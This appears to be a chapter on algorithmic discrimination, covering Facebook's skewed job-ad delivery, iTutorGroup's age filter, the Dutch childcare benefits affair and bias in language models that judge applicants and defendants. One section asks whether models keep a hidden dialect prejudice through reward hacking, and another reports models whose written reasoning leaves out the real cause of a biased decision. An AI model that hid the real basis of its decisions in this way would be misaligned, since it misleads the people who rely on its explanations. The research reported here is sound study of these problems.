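For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran the website's advertisement on Facebook in 191 countries. It read "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They asked Facebook to show it to all adults and set the same maximum price per click for men and women. They call this a field test rather than an experiment because they did not randomise who saw the advertisement.

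Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, or 28% more often to men. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45%. Women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap between the number of men and the number of women it reached was even larger.

Click rates don't explain the gap, because women were more likely to click, with an average rate of 0.167% against 0.131% for men. A shortage of women on Facebook doesn't explain it either. In the United States, women made up 54% of users, and an advertiser looking for people interested in science or engineering could reach 33 million women and 26 million men. The gap also had no clear relation to women's education or employment in each country.

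Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the likely cause was the higher price of advertising to women. Facebook's average suggested bid was 45 cents per click, and it advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more for women than for men. The premium was largest for women between 25 and 44. In data from an online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to put something in their baskets, which may explain the premium.

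The careers website nevertheless paid the same for each click, about 12.1 cents for men and for women. Lambrecht and Tucker attribute this to the website setting one maximum bid for everyone and losing more of the auctions to reach women. They call their evidence suggestive because they could not observe the auctions. Similar advertisements on Google, Instagram and Twitter were also shown to more men than women. Instagram had the widest gap, possibly in part because women there were less likely than men to click.

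### How the auction produces a gap

Facebook holds an auction whenever it has room to show somebody an advertisement. Every advertisement whose chosen audience includes that person competes, and the software gives each one a score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

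The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking the advertisement. The advertisement with the highest total value wins, and stronger competition raises the price. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Facebook's software chooses the bids for them.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each open Facebook once. A careers website bids 20 cents a click for anyone, and the software predicts that 2% of viewers will click, so the bid is worth 0.4 cents a view. There is always a rival bid worth 0.3 cents a view. A homeware shop also bids 0.6 cents a view for its past customers, who are 500 of the women and 200 of the men. For simplicity, this example ignores quality scores, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

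The careers website loses 700 auctions to the shop and wins the other 1,300. As a result, 800 men and 500 women see its notice. It pays 0.3 cents for every view, so it cannot tell from its bill that women are more expensive to reach.

If the website raised its bid to 31 cents a click, or 0.62 cents a view, it would win every auction. Views would then cost an average of 0.36 cents for men and 0.45 cents for women, and the total bill would rise from $3.90 to $8.10. Software set to get as many views as possible on a $4 budget will buy the cheap ones, which are mostly men's. The shop in the example bid for women's views only to sell them homeware, and nobody wanted to keep women from seeing the notice.

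### The same audience and budget, with different jobs

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether advertisements are shown to more men because women cost more to reach. They ran one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, which fits that explanation.

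They then kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the job. They advertised eleven kinds of work, with five pictures for each, and asked Facebook to aim for clicks. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. Taxi jobs went to an audience that was 75% Black. (Facebook doesn't report race, so the researchers inferred it from location, using North Carolina voter records.)

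Competition from other advertisers can't explain these differences, because the advertisements ran at the same time, for the same audience and on the same budget, so they faced the same rivals. The difference was in Facebook's estimate of who would respond to each one.

The software seems to make that estimate before anybody has responded. Ali and colleagues took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square. When they aimed these at all US users, the audience for the "male" squares was still roughly 60% male, compared with about 45% for the "female" squares. Facebook was evidently classifying the pictures automatically and using the results to choose who saw the advertisements.

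This leaves a gap in Lambrecht and Tucker's argument. They showed that women did not click less on the science notice, so a prediction that they would could not have been accurate. But the software may have wrongly predicted that women would be less interested, and both price and prediction may have affected who saw the notice. In the invented auction, if the software predicted a 1% click rate for women instead of 2%, the website's bid for them would be worth 0.2 cents a view. No women would see the notice, so Facebook would never collect the clicks that could prove the prediction wrong.

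### How far this resembles the vase

The part of the gap that comes from price closely resembles the vase example. Facebook's software shows the ad to fewer women because reaching them costs more and its objective has no term for a balanced audience, just as the robot's had none for vases. A designer could read the whole formula without noticing a problem. Lambrecht and Tucker make a similar point about proposals to publish the code of such systems, which they say would have shown regulators only an apparently reasonable attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

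A single robot breaks the vase, but the price gap depends on what thousands of unrelated advertisers are willing to pay. An engineer who tested the careers advertisement without the homeware shop would have found nothing wrong.

The part that comes from prediction fits less well, because the delivery software is meant to choose people who seem likely to click, just as hiring software is meant to sort applicants. The software also doesn't overlook sex the way the robot overlooks the vase. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the complainants, says that Facebook's owner, Meta, accepted at a hearing in the Netherlands that sex was one of the data points it used to decide who sees which advertisement. Showing lumber jobs mostly to men is therefore more like doing the task crudely than like causing damage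 while doing it.

### When an unintended effect stops being an accident

If a robot breaks a vase every week while cleaning, and its owner sees this and changes nothing, the breakages become harder to call accidents. The owner still doesn't want broken vases, but has decided that the cleaning is worth the loss.

Whether the gap on Facebook was an accident therefore depends on who knew about it and who could do something about it. Facebook had the evidence before any researcher did, because it gives advertisers a breakdown of their audience by sex, and those figures showed Lambrecht and Tucker's main result. Perhaps nobody at the company had added them up, but that was a weak excuse once the two researchers had circulated their results in 2018, and a weaker one after Ali and colleagues published theirs in April 2019. When the US housing department sued Facebook over housing advertisements,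 the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination, but Ali and colleagues' study provided some.

The careers website knew about the gap too, but could do little about it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that each sex would get its share. Facebook rejected them, citing federal discrimination law, because it did not allow job advertisements aimed at one sex. A rule meant to stop employers from deliberately excluding women thus prevented an advertiser from reaching more of them. The gap could therefore still be an accident for the website even after Facebook had chosen to let it continue.

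A company may keep running a harmful system without wanting the harm, because repairs take time and a hasty one may make things worse. But the company has to show what it did in the meantime.

### The settlement and the repair

The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case about algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act, according to Axios' *Meta to rework housing ad system under DOJ discrimination settlement* (2022). The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who received housing advertisements. Under the settlement, Meta stopped using one advertising tool for housing and built a new one, the Variance Reduction System, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. The system was ready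 by January 2023, nearly four years after Ali and colleagues' paper.

The system compares the people who see an advertisement with those who could have seen it. If $e_g$ is group $g$'s share of all the advertising views that eligible users received in the past 30 days, and $d_g$ is its share of this advertisement's views, then

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

While an advertisement runs, the software measures the variance and raises or lowers bids to reduce it. Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by race.

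This resembles a remedy that Amodei and colleagues proposed for side effects, a penalty for moving away from a baseline. It avoids the worst problem with that remedy, because the baseline is the people available to see the advertisement rather than the people who got such jobs or homes in the past. But the limit is loose. Men accounted for 56% of the science notice's views, so its variance from an even split would have been only 6%.

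The targets also change what counts as an accident. Once Meta and the government have agreed how much imbalance is acceptable and in how many advertisements, they have chosen to allow any imbalance within those limits.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advertisements with and without it. With the system, the variance by race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs. The variance by sex was already under 5% in most pairs. But on average, advertisements run with the system reached 9.8% fewer people, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six comparisons for a hair-product advertisement, both groups saw the advertisement less with the system.

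The formula also counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

The settlement covers only housing, though Meta chose to extend the system to jobs and credit. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of its views went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% they found without the system, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one advertisement, and for race rather than sex, so the result can't show how Facebook now delivers an advertisement about science careers. It does suggest that Meta applied a weaker standard to job advertisements, for which no court required the system.

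The researchers used a simpler method, splitting the budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women and running a campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Facebook had refused to run similar separate campaigns for Lambrecht and Tucker.

### Rulings and audits in 2025 and 2026

European regulators have since ruled on job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show advertisements for real vacancies, using neutral wording and pictures. According to Bannor, Facebook showed jobs for electricians and repairers mostly to men, and jobs for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women.

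On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that this was indirect sex discrimination, roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). On that view, a company can't defend itself by saying that it never checked its algorithm. Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

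In October 2025, France's rights watchdog also found indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make changes within three months, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the ruling. A company may reasonably dispute whether a disparity is unlawful, but by then Meta could hardly have been surprised that one existed.

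Researchers are still finding skewed delivery of advertisements for education, jobs and housing, according to repeated audits cited in *Into the Unknown* (2026). The paper also reports testing a way to reduce the skew in a live campaign that offered resources to small-business owners.

### The four tests

The science job advertisement passes the intention test, since there is no evidence that the website or Facebook wanted fewer women to see it. The case for calling the skew an accident on Facebook's part became much weaker after 2019, when Facebook knew about it and could change the system.

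Whether this case meets the departure test depends on whose aim counts. The website wanted to reach both sexes, but Facebook's software showed its advertisements to more men than women. Facebook wanted the software to find cheap clicks, which it did. The broad 2016 definition refers to the designer's objective, which favours using Facebook's aim, but it also refers to the task for which people deployed the system, which in this case the website had set.

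The fault test gives different results for price and prediction. No part of the auction malfunctions when a shop outbids a careers website, so the only possible fault is that the objective leaves out who sees the job advertisement. Prediction can involve a more ordinary mistake, such as when software shows what looks like a blank square mostly to men because of a picture that people can't see.

The result of the remedy test depends on how the platform closes the gap. If it shows the advertisement to fewer men and no more women, the figures balance but just as many women miss the advertisement. Splitting the budget between men and women would reach more women, although advertising to them still costs more and someone has to pay the difference.

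## Nationality and age used on purpose: Dutch childcare benefits and iTutorGroup

In the health-care, face-analysis, COMPAS and advertising cases, nobody seems to have wanted the disparity. Other systems discriminate because they were designed to use a protected trait. A tutoring company allegedly set its recruitment software to reject older applicants, and the Dutch tax authority used a model that gave people a higher risk score for not being Dutch citizens. The alleged age limit was clearly not an accident. The Dutch case is harder to classify because nationality was included in the model deliberately, but most of the harm to families came from what officials did afterwards.

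### An age limit that worked as written

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. A woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. According to HR Dive, about a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She had changed nothing else, so the date almost certainly made the difference.

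The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup in May 2022. The agency alleged that the company had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 people this way. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000, or at most about $1,800 per rejected applicant.

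A judge approved the settlement in September 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc.* The settlement bars the company from asking for a date of birth before making a job offer. iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, but the order was still in force in August 2025 in case the company started again.

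No court ruled on whether the allegation was true. The two sides had planned to argue first about whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, a question unrelated to the software. In the agency's announcement of the settlement, its lawyer Jeffrey Burstein argued that remote workers are employees when a company closely controls how they do their jobs (EEOC, 2025).

If the allegation is true, the software worked as intended. A rule that compares a date of birth with a limit needs no training data or proxy, and the software would have malfunctioned only if it had, for example, let a 56-year-old woman through. The separate age limits for men and women also make a mistake unlikely, because somebody had to choose both. The Clearinghouse classes the case as disparate treatment.

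### How the Dutch model chose whom to check

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and calculates the correct amount later, so a mistake on the form can leave parents owing money. A division of the tax authority pays the benefit to about 583,000 households.

From 2013 the division used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications officials should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. The division trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare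 centre. The model used the scorecard to give each application a score between 0 and 1, and each month officials reviewed the 100 applications with the highest scores.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard for May 2018, non-citizens apparently got 8 points and citizens lost 1. The division's director said that a foreign nationality raised the score but could not by itself produce a high one. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with both Dutch and foreign nationality as Dutch.

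Nationality had some bearing on these claims because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but citizenship is a crude proxy for lawful residence. The authority suggested an indicator that would treat citizens, registered residents from other EU countries and foreigners with a valid residence permit alike. It concluded that using citizenship instead was discriminatory because the division had no objective justification for it.

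The division dropped the indicator in October 2018 because, it said, retraining had shown that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors.

Even while the indicator helped, the training examples may have exaggerated the risk from foreign applicants. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applications, and 10% of each group contain an error. Officials check 100 Dutch and 300 foreign applications at random, and find about 10 and 30 errors. If all unchecked applications are counted as correct in the training data, foreigners look three times as risky. It is unclear whether this happened, but officials were singling out foreigners by other means.

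In January 2014, for example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials retrieved information on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The officials' own analysis found no link between nationality and abuse. They did not use the model for this search, which they could run on an ordinary database.

Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, has published odds ratios showing how unevenly the checks and penalties fell on people of foreign descent. A ratio of 1 would mean that they and everyone else were equally likely to be selected.

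| Check or penalty | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Team investigating organised fraud | 16.10 | not available |
| Label of "intent or gross negligence" | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

If the model had selected 1% of other applicants in 2014, an odds ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 7.8% of those of foreign descent. The citizenship indicator can't account for all of that disparity, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and the indicator counted them as Dutch. Any disparity among them must have come from other indicators. The team investigating organised fraud produced an even larger disparity than the model.

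### What officials did with the selections

A high score could delay payment while an official asked the parents for documents. The official could see the score but not the reasons for it. Parents who asked which document was missing or wrong often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

The model had no direct role after that point, and strict repayment rules caused much of the harm that followed. Officials took an "all-or-nothing" approach, in which a small error could cost a family its whole benefit. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), from a committee of the lower house of parliament, lists errors that had led to full repayment, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and a wrong hourly rate.

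Suppose a poor family's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state advances €9,600 and the parents owe the other €400, but they have proof of paying only €300. If officials recalculated the benefit on the €9,900 in proven payments, the family would have to return €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it would have to return all €9,600. A high-earning family that made the same mistake would lose about €3,300. The rule did not mention nationality or income, but it took the most money from poor families because they needed the largest benefits.

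An official could also label parents as fraudsters. If those parents had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically added a label of "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from paying in instalments. It applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. Brenninkmeijer (2021) writes in *‘De grondbeginselen van de rechtsstaat zijn geschonden’ als ‘verschrikkelijk ongeluk’* that a later check of a sample found the label unjustified in 94% of cases. This shows that officials had rarely established guilt, but it doesn't prove that 94% were innocent, because some of the labels failed the check for lack of recorded reasons.

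Nobody knows exactly how many families the affair harmed. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward, and Amnesty counted about 70,000 affected children. Some families lost their homes, and some parents became ill or divorced.

If officials kept to 100 applications a month, they would have reviewed about 7,200 in the six years from 2013 to 2018, so the model can't have selected most of these parents. The true number may be higher, since the division also said that officials in principle checked every application with a score above 0.8. But officials also identified suspects in other ways. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, for example, they treated all the parents who used it as suspects. Amnesty doesn't attribute all the harm to the model either.

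### What the government admitted

In July 2017 the Dutch tax authority denied to the data protection authority that it used nationality to choose whom to check, and it did not correct the statement until April 2019. The government has admitted that officials were more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. That cabinet called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government.

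The state secretary for finance accepted the data protection authority's conclusions, including the finding of discrimination, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). In November 2021 the authority fined the tax service €2.75 million, Nextens reported.

The government and its critics still disagreed about what kind of discrimination it was. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality, but could not establish that the tax service had aimed to sort people by race or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty called it racial profiling, arguing that the indicator reflected an assumption that foreigners were more likely to commit fraud. The government replied that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, but this is a weak reply because the answer to that question changed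 the score.

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom officials had wrongly accused of fraud, and by mid-2021 it had paid 19,000 people. But in April 2024 the parliamentary committee wrote that compensation was going badly and was causing discontent and distrust. Dutch agencies have also not settled how far they may use data to look for fraud. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to such profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

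### The case for calling it political

Prime Minister Mark Rutte called the affair a "terrible accident". Alex Brenninkmeijer, a former national ombudsman, used the phrase in the title of an article disputing it. He argues that a series of mistakes can't explain the affair. In one respect, he writes, the system worked "perfectly", because it delivered the ruthless campaign against fraud that successive cabinets wanted.

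The campaign against benefits fraud began before the model was introduced. In their 2010 agreement, the coalition parties promised to recover benefits paid in error, whatever the size of the fraud. Pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The government also expected enforcement to pay for itself. The head of the tax authority recalled an expected return of about €3.40 for every euro spent.

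This target gave officials a reason not to check whether a family was innocent, because checking cost money and reduced the return. If the hypothetical family above repays €9,600, the money counts towards the target whether they committed fraud or forgot to keep a receipt.

Officials and ministers were also warned repeatedly. The state's own lawyers advised against the all-or-nothing approach, which Brenninkmeijer says was a policy choice and not a legal requirement. The country's highest administrative court nevertheless upheld it for years. A minister received letters from ruined parents in 2013 and 2014. In March 2017 a senior lawyer in the benefits division wrote that the division's approach was unlawful and that it should compensate the victims, but managers ignored the memo.

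The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a later parliamentary inquiry, also attributes the affair to what individuals chose, did or failed to do, calling it "no natural phenomenon". The inquiry blames parliament too, for passing bad laws and then pressing for harsher enforcement.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) extends the argument to the software, saying that discrimination was central to its design from the start. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports for the model as a whole, because the citizenship indicator was one of several dozen and the division dropped it when it stopped being useful.

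### The case for calling it a failure

The opposite view is that officials wanted to catch cheats, and that ruining honest parents was a failure by their own standard. The director of the benefits division told investigators that the model was meant to catch errors early, while the state was still paying advances, so that parents would not face large repayments at the end of the year. Measured against that aim, the outcome was a disaster, because families were ruined by the kind of debt the model was supposed to prevent.

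Brenninkmeijer writes that nobody decided to "get" these parents. In his account, officials applied the rules without checking how they affected people, and those in charge either did not receive or did not act on the warnings that should have stopped this. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, one member said the facts did not support blaming a handful of villains with an evil plan, however satisfying that would be. The data protection authority also concluded that organisations can discriminate unintentionally when they process personal data.

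This is a reasonable account of how the affair began, and it fits the 2016 definition of an accident fairly well. People wanted to find fraud, and the system they built to do so led to accusations against parents who had made minor errors. But an organisation that wants to find fraudsters has to check whether the people it accuses are guilty. The tax authority instead inferred intent from the size of a debt, and did so for years, to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

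Nobody has established what individual officials intended. When members of parliament asked whether officials had deliberately used nationality to treat people differently, the inquiry committee replied that it had not investigated their intentions. Even without malice, there is a case for a political harm, because ministers and managers chose a policy, received evidence of what it was doing to families and continued with it. Managers had that evidence from the senior lawyer's memo by March 2017 at the latest.

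### The four tests

According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup's rule was meant to reject older people, so the case fails the intention test. In the Dutch case, the answer depends on which harm we consider. Somebody chose to score non-citizens as riskier, so that difference in treatment was deliberate, but there is no proof that anyone wanted to single out Dutch citizens of foreign descent or to ruin innocent families.

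iTutorGroup's software did not depart from what its designers wanted either. The Dutch system departed from the director's aim of sparing parents large debts, but not from the cabinets' aim of recovering as much money as possible. What officials did after the warnings is better evidence of their priorities than the director's later explanation, so the Dutch case mostly fails the departure test.

The age limit has no software fault under the fault test. The Dutch model did have an ordinary fault, a crude proxy for lawful residence, and its training examples may have been another. But a rule outside the model made a family repay €9,600 over a missing €100.

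The remedy test gives an odd result for iTutorGroup, because deleting the age limit would remove the wrong, at least for future applicants, even though the case is plainly not an accident. So the fact that a harm is easy to repair is not evidence that it was unintended. In the Netherlands, the division deleted the citizenship indicator, but this did not cancel anyone's debt.

What iTutorGroup allegedly did is better described as misuse than as an accident. The company may have had nothing against older people and merely preferred young tutors, but it would still have chosen to refuse older people work, and the refusal is the harm. Discrimination is misuse rather than an accident when somebody chose to put the group at a disadvantage, and using a protected trait on purpose is not enough. For example, Northpointe sold a separate version of COMPAS for women, which could have made women's scores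 more accurate, and Imana and colleagues divided an advertising budget by race and sex to reach more people in every group.

By that standard, the search through all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants was misuse of a database, and the citizenship indicator comes close to misuse of the model, because both times officials chose to subject foreigners to extra suspicion. The ruin of the families doesn't count as misuse, because nobody has shown that officials wanted it. But officials had been warned for years, so it was no longer an accident either.

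## Language models that judge job applicants and defendants

Dutch officials built nationality into their risk model, and iTutorGroup allegedly built age into its recruitment software. Companies that make large language models try to prevent discrimination. They train a model to continue text from a huge collection of writing, then train it further to answer as they want, which includes answering without prejudice. Anyone can then paste a CV into the model and ask whether to interview the person. When a model discriminates despite clear instructions not to, its designers' intentions are much less in doubt than those of COMPAS's designers or the Dutch tax authority.

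### Judging people by dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted an experiment from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race. In one version, they used 2,019 pairs of tweets, and the two tweets in each pair had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". In the other, the tweets had unrelated meanings, as two job applicants' posts would.

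The researchers put each tweet into a sentence like "a person who says this tends to be" and measured how likely each model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or another adjective. The adjectives the models linked to African American English were closest to the stereotypes of Black people that Americans had reported in a 1933 survey, and were even less favourable. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text showed that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain this.

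When the same method was used to match speakers with occupations, the models linked African American English most with jobs like cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time if the defendant used African American English and 22.8% if the defendant used standard English.

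These percentages are dated, since they pool results from models released between 2019 and 2023. Ten of the twelve versions tested had no training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. The test was also unlike a real trial, because no court would try someone on the basis of a tweet. The percentages show that dialect alone changed the models' decisions, but they don't estimate what would happen in a real case.

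The more relevant comparison is between GPT-3, which had no such training, and its successor GPT-3.5, which did. Hofmann and colleagues rated each model's adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt gave only their dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a statistically insignificant change. The gap between the two averages therefore grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1.

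### Whether this is reward hacking

This looks like reward hacking. Human raters saw a model that spoke well of Black people, much as the owner of the cleaning robot sees no mess after the robot has covered it up.

But the robot covers the mess because doing so earns it reward. The comparison gives no evidence that GPT-3.5 gained anything by keeping its prejudice about dialect, which existed before the feedback and stayed about the same. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the common feedback datasets, which contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Without such examples, raters can't correct the prejudice. GPT-3.5's open prejudice also declined, whereas the robot has cleaned nothing.

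The feedback may sometimes do active harm. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, often give lower scores to text in African American English. If so, training would push models away from the dialect, and the fault would be a bad objective. This wouldn't be reward hacking, because the model would be doing just what it was rewarded for.

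The comparison does hold for the developers. If they test only for open prejudice, their results will improve with each round of training, and they may conclude that they have solved the problem when their tests no longer measure it.

### Instructions that worked only in simple tests

Developers can also tell a model outright not to discriminate. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried this in 2023. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, wrote up 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, from granting parole to approving a mortgage, and varied only the age, race and sex of the person concerned. If $p_g$ is the model's probability of answering yes for someone in group $g$, and $p_0$ is its probability for a 60-year-old white man, their discrimination score is roughly the average of

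$$\log\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A score of 1 would turn a 50% chance into 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people over white men, and disfavoured people over 60. When the researchers added a statement that discrimination was illegal, the average score dropped to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions against bias stopped working once the task looked more like real hiring. They gave models real CVs from people in information technology, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four such instructions. In the simple version, the gaps between groups were close to zero. To make the task more realistic, they then added a company's name, its location and a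 description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the demand for top candidates.

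Nobody has fully explained why the instructions failed. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in the description of Meta was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. They found the same pattern with a description of Palantir.

The gap may have been smaller in the simple test partly because that test was easier to pass. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in it, and a preference can't help a candidate whom the model would accept under any name. In the realistic test, Mistral accepted only 40%, so many more candidates were near the borderline. But this can't explain the whole increase. If Mistral's preference had stayed the same on Tamkin and colleagues' scale, the lower acceptance rate would have widened the gap from 2 points to only about 4. The added details also seem to have strengthened the preference.

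### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks then changed the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on descriptions of people that differed by race, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages as the direction in which the model represents race. They did the same for sex.

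Call such a direction $u$, scaled to length one, and let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. The edit replaces every activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the direction. If CVs with Black-sounding names average 4 on this line and those with white-sounding names average 2, the edit moves everyone to 3. The rest of the activation stays as it was, so the model can still read about the candidate's degree and experience.

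In the four open models the researchers edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. They had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs. Unlike removing names from the CVs, it also reduced a preference for candidates who belonged to alumni groups of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over otherwise identical candidates from Georgetown or Emory.

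The edit lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, though two other models lost less than half a point. In the realistic hiring test, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67%. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, can't account for a rise this large. The largest gap they report for these models in that test is 11 points, and closing it by raising one group to the level of the other would lift the average by only 5.5 points. The edit must have changed something else about how the model judged candidates. An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet can't make the edit, because it requires access to the model's internals.

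### Explanations that leave out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an employer may not be able to find discrimination by reading it. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the stated ground that her skills from years of government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

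*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for biases that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. The program suggests features that might affect a decision, rewrites each application with and without the feature, and checks whether the decision changes and whether the reasoning gives the feature as a cause. On the same CVs, seven models showed preferences of about 3 to 5 points that their reasoning mostly left out. Five favoured women, and five favoured names that sound Black. One, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't ask for Spanish.

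Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed more than the other models. One racial feature appeared in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In loan decisions, its responses sometimes mentioned the applicant's background and described it as irrelevant. But a feature can affect a decision even when the reasoning dismisses it, so readers can't rely on those statements.

### Models from 2024 to 2026

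The largest recent audit suggests that the gaps in hiring are now smaller and mostly favour Black-sounding names, the reverse of the pattern among human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists had found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex.

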